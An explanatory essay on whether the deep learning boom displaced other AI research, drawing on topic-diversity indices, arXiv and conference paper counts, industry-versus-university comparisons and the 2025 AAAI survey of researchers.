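Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained AlexNet for about a week on two graphics cards made for video games. Its first layers learned to detect edges and patches of colour, so nobody had to choose which image features to measure. Much of the design resembled the Bell Labs networks that had read digits, but AlexNet had about 60 million adjustable weights. By 2015 the winning error rate in the ImageNet competition was 3.6%.

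Within a few years deep learning had replaced most of the earlier statistical methods for recognising images. Those methods declined because neural networks, which most computer scientists had once dismissed, gave much better results with the new data and hardware. The earlier methods still worked, and their sponsors had not withdrawn.

Vision research grew very fast as its methods changed. CVPR, the main vision conference, received about 1,900 submissions in 2012 and about 13,000 in 2025, an increase of roughly 16% a year. It accepted almost 2,900 papers in 2025, about 32 times as many as ICAPS, the planning conference, accepted in 2026. At that rate of growth, CVPR adds more papers in a typical year than ICAPS publishes in total.

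## Diversity measures and surveys: did deep learning displace other work?

Deep learning took a much larger share of AI research after 2012, but there is little evidence that output on other methods fell as a result. The boom brought in so many papers that an older subject could grow and still lose share. Diversity indices measure how evenly researchers spread their work over topics, and surveys record what researchers think the field is missing. We also need counts of papers and records of which fields authors came from to find out whether deep learning drew researchers away from other work.

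### How a diversity index works

A common index squares each topic's share of papers, adds up the squares and subtracts the total from one:

D = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

D is the chance that two papers picked at random are on different topics. If four topics each have 25% of the papers, D is 1 − 4 × 0.25² = 0.75. If one topic has 70% and the other three have 10% each, D falls to 1 − (0.49 + 0.03) = 0.48.

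The invented figures below show two ways to reach 0.48.

| Situation | Papers on deep learning | Papers on each of three other topics | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 0.75 |
| Field grows to 2,000 papers | 1,400 | 200 | 0.48 |
| Field stays at 400 papers | 280 | 40 | 0.48 |

The other topics double their output when the field grows, but lose 60% of it when the field stays the same size. The index is the same in both cases, although only the second would be a decline in the ordinary sense.

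### Diversity rose before it levelled off

The best-known measurements come from Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?* From 1.84 million arXiv articles posted up to August 2020, they took the roughly 89,000 in four AI and machine learning categories, then added articles from other categories that used AI terms unusually often. They used a topic model to sort the words of the abstracts into 750 topics and discarded 193 as too general or too hard to interpret.

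They measured diversity in three ways:

- **Balance** depends only on the topics' shares. One version uses the sum of squares described above, which economists call the Herfindahl index.
- **Rao-Stirling diversity** also considers how different the topics are. Suppose a field is split equally between two topics. If the distance between them is 0.2, the pair contributes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05. If the distance is 0.9, it contributes 0.225. Topics that often appear in the same papers count as close.
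- **Weitzman diversity** adds up the distances between topics and ignores their sizes, so a field with one huge topic and many tiny, unusual ones can still score highly.

Balance and Rao-Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising in 2017. Weitzman diversity grew earlier and then mostly levelled off. Klinger and colleagues found much the same pattern when they sampled 1,000 papers from each year between 2010 and 2020. They could check the early figures this way, which might otherwise have been unreliable because 94% of the AI papers appeared after 2012.

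AI research became more varied during the first five years of the deep learning boom, which counts against the view that deep learning simply displaced other work. Work on vision, language, security, robotics and the social effects of AI gained share. Topics typical of arXiv's artificial intelligence category, which leans towards symbolic methods, lost share. Statistical methods other than deep learning also lost share, but only slightly.

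The rise in topic diversity may partly reflect how topic models work. They group words, so their topics mix tasks with methods. Neural networks for reading brain scans, steering cars and choosing advertisements can count as three topics even if the method is nearly the same. Diversity of methods could therefore have fallen while diversity of topics rose.

The OECD essay *Is there a narrowing of AI research?*, which summarises these results for policymakers, describes diversity as stagnating and even starting to decline from the mid-2010s. Stagnation is the safer description, because the main charts are mostly flat after 2017. One version of the Weitzman measure drops in 2020, possibly because that year's data are incomplete, and some additional tests also show a decline.

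### Companies and universities

Klinger and colleagues found that company research was less diverse than other research on every measure. They compared repeated samples of 1,000 papers with company authors and 1,000 without, so that the larger body of university work would not look more diverse just because of its size.

Their comparison of individual organisations is less convincing. It covers 188 organisations from 2018 to 2020 and adjusts for how many papers each published. Of the 18 estimates, 15 show companies as less diverse than other organisations, but only five are statistically significant at the 5% level. Some universities, including MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, were also among the narrowest organisations.

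Companies focused on subjects such as recommendation systems, online advertising and software for graphics chips. Universities did relatively more work on health, law and ethics, and on swarm optimisation, an older technique in which many candidate solutions move through the possibilities together.

*Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) also found that academic papers covered a wider range of topics than industrial ones in every field of AI it examined. Liang and colleagues found that academic papers combined earlier work in more unusual ways, while industry produced more of the leading models. In 2022, industry teams produced 25 of the state-of-the-art language and vision models in the study's data, and academic teams produced two.

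If companies research a narrower range of topics than universities, growth in their share of research could narrow the whole field even if no university researcher changes subject. But the share of AI papers involving the 15 most active companies fell from about 25% in 2015–2019 to almost 20% in early 2020. Their output had not fallen, but their share shrank because other organisations were publishing more.

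In large language model research, by contrast, industry's share of papers fell along with its output. *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research* reports that the share was smaller in 2023 than in 2018–2022, largely because Google and other big technology companies published less. However, a company that stops publishing may still be doing the research.

### Why researchers might crowd into one method

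The OECD essay proposes two mechanisms. Economies of scale and scope make a technology more attractive as more people use it. Neural networks also benefited from graphics chips, which were designed for video games but happened to suit them. Once the networks began to outperform other methods, companies invested in better chips, larger datasets and free software for them. A new doctoral student could then start from working code and trained models in neural networks, but would have far less to build on in logic programming.

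The other mechanism is a collective choice problem, in which sensible individual decisions lead to a poor result for the group. A researcher with three years of funding has good reason to choose the method most likely to produce a publishable result in that time. The field might benefit if someone tried a less promising alternative, but that person would bear most of the risk. Competition between companies and between countries adds to the pressure for quick results.

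Unlike an AI winter, both mechanisms can work during a boom, without any sponsor cutting a budget. They would weaken a subfield by reducing its supply of new students and tools, perhaps for years before its output fell.

Companies probably strengthen both effects, because they own large datasets and computers and want methods they can use soon. But Klinger and colleagues did not test what caused the levelling off, and they did not track grants. Much of the money for deep learning was new private investment, so its growth is not evidence that planning or knowledge representation lost funding.

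### Measurements from the years of large language models

Computer science as a whole has become less varied. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.5 million full papers from five disciplines between 2015 and 2025. They measured the distance between pairs of papers on a scale from 0 (identical distributions of words or technical terms) to 1 (no overlap). The average distance hardly changed in physics and mathematics. In computer science it fell at an almost constant rate from 2015, slowing slightly after 2021.

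Large language models became widely available only in late 2022, so they cannot have started this decline. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute it to computer scientists concentrating on subjects such as deep learning and, later, generative AI. Changes in how people write papers could also explain part of it. Standard notices about licences and authors' roles explained much of an apparent fall in biomedical diversity, and computer science papers have also become more standardised. For example, the proportion with a "Related Work" section rose from 32% to 66%.

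In 2015–2017, diversity was falling in computer science as a whole but still rising within AI. This could happen if AI made up a growing share of computer science papers. If that share rose from 20% to 50%, for example, the chance that two random papers are both about AI would rise from 4% (0.2²) to 25% (0.5²). The average pair of papers can therefore become more alike even if AI papers become more varied.

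A larger study, an October 2026 preprint by Beichen Lu, Honglin Bao and colleagues, covers about 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. *Study of 7.2 million papers* (Popular AI, 2026) summarises the preprint, whose results suggest that major AI breakthroughs draw so much attention to the winning approach that the range of ideas available for the next discovery begins to shrink. This supports the OECD's concern but does not show that progress in AI has slowed.

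A subject can also stop growing while it is still large. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) ranks topics at five AI conferences from 2017 to 2025 by volume and growth. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, scores highest for volume and zero for growth. Large language models score highest for growth. "Deep learning" also scores zero for growth, although language models are themselves deep networks. Researchers may have stopped using the term as a topic because most readers now take the method for granted.

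The clearest evidence that work can lose share while its output grows comes from software engineering, outside AI's own subfields. *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026) compares papers at three conferences in that field in 2018–2022 and 2023–2025. AI papers accounted for 93.1% of the increase in average yearly output, so other work lost share. Yet at two of the conferences, ICSE and ASE, the number of papers without AI also grew.

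At the third conference, FSE, the number of papers without AI fell by more than the number of AI papers rose, so the conference shrank overall. Displacement may explain part of that fall, but something else must have contributed.

There is better evidence that people moved. *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research*, which covers 16,979 papers, found that about half of the first authors of language-model papers in 2023 were newcomers from parts of computer science other than language research. But a vision researcher who writes one paper on language models may go on publishing about vision, so this figure doesn't show how many people left their old fields.

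### What researchers think the field is missing

AAAI, the largest American AI association, surveyed its community about the direction of research (AAAI, 2025). The survey drew 475 responses, about 20% of them from students. Two thirds of respondents worked mainly in universities and 19% worked in corporate research. Just over half were in North America. The panel of 24 researchers who interpreted the answers included Rodney Brooks and the planning researchers Henry Kautz and Bart Selman, so it was not a group of deep learning specialists.

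Respondents chose which subjects to answer questions about. Their answers on reasoning and robotics suggest a wish for more than larger neural networks:

| Subject | Proportion who answered | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Just over 55% | 61.8% thought human-level reasoning would need at least half symbolic techniques; 76.9% rated combining learning and reasoning as very important |
| AI with a physical body | 31% | 75% thought embodiment important for future research; 72% considered robotics useful or essential for studying it |

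The 61.8% result on symbolic techniques comes from the about 260 people who answered the questions on reasoning, so it represents about 160 people, or about a third of the whole sample. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* overstates the result by presenting it as the view of over 60% of researchers. Most of those who answered the reasoning questions also said that reasoning was relevant to their own work, which gave them a reason to value it.

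The same group showed less interest in the traditional strengths of symbolic AI. Only 37.4% said that a process must guarantee correct results to count as reasoning, and 23.7% said it must use a formal system and solver. The panel acknowledged that formal reasoning was much less fashionable than generative AI and suggested that supporters of formal reasoning explain its successes better.

The Decoder reports that 76% of respondents thought scaling up existing approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities). The panel said current methods were weak in long-term planning, continuous learning, memory of past events and causal reasoning.

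Some of these judgements are already out of date. The panel finished its work in spring 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro has since solved more problems than leading specialised planners in a planning test. Planning is no longer a simple example of what language models cannot do, though the result doesn't show that one method is enough for everything.

An older survey also shows how poorly experts can predict which approach will succeed. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a recent posting of a survey from 2012 and 2013, reports which approaches respondents thought might contribute most to human-level AI. Respondents could choose several, and 47.9% chose cognitive science, 39.6% neural networks and 21.3% logic-based systems. Neural networks thus ranked below cognitive science shortly before they transformed the field.

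### Is concentration a mistake?

Luc Steels, Ann Dooms and Remi van Trijp argue for a wider range of approaches in *History of Ideas in the Science of AI* (2026). They describe AI as an ecosystem of ideas that change, combine, disappear and sometimes become useful again decades later. They think the focus on dominant approaches such as generative AI now threatens this variety. Van Trijp's research on language is an example of what could be lost. According to VUB (2026), their university in Brussels, he studies how meanings emerge and change among speakers, whereas statistical language models mainly capture a language as it is now.

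The return of neural networks supports this argument, since a few researchers kept the approach alive when most of the field had rejected it. But histories give more space to abandoned ideas that returned than to those that led nowhere, so one revival does not show how often such persistence succeeds.

In *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research*, Jensen, Danks and colleagues (2025) recommend using the current approach while also funding alternatives. They point out that the US government funded earlier alternatives long before anyone knew which would succeed. Their six candidates for future research include embodied AI, groups of cooperating agents, chips that imitate nerve cells, and neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with logic and stored knowledge.

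The OECD essay gives the main reply to these arguments, which is that concentration may make research more efficient because fewer people spend years on dead ends. Deep learning brought large gains in vision, speech and translation, so many researchers had good scientific reasons to adopt it. The essay answers that a field should support several methods, as an investor holds several assets, because deep learning has weaknesses that another method might avoid. This is a good reason to keep some alternatives, but it doesn't establish how many. A diversity index can't settle that question, because nobody knows what value would be best.

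Symbolic methods have also survived as parts of larger systems. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined neural networks with a traditional search through possible moves. Some language models now use calculators, databases and formal planners. The AAAI panel adds that logical solvers remain essential for checking computer hardware and software, where a plausible answer is not enough.

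In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus see such combinations as the way forward and reject the view that scaling is all AI needs. But neural and symbolic programs are hard to join because a network spreads its knowledge over many numerical weights, while a logical program needs separate, explicit statements. Jensen and colleagues say researchers have not found a general way to connect the two.

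These combined systems also make displacement harder to measure. If a paper on a language model that uses a logical solver is counted only as language-model research, the share of the literature on logical solvers can fall even as more people use them.
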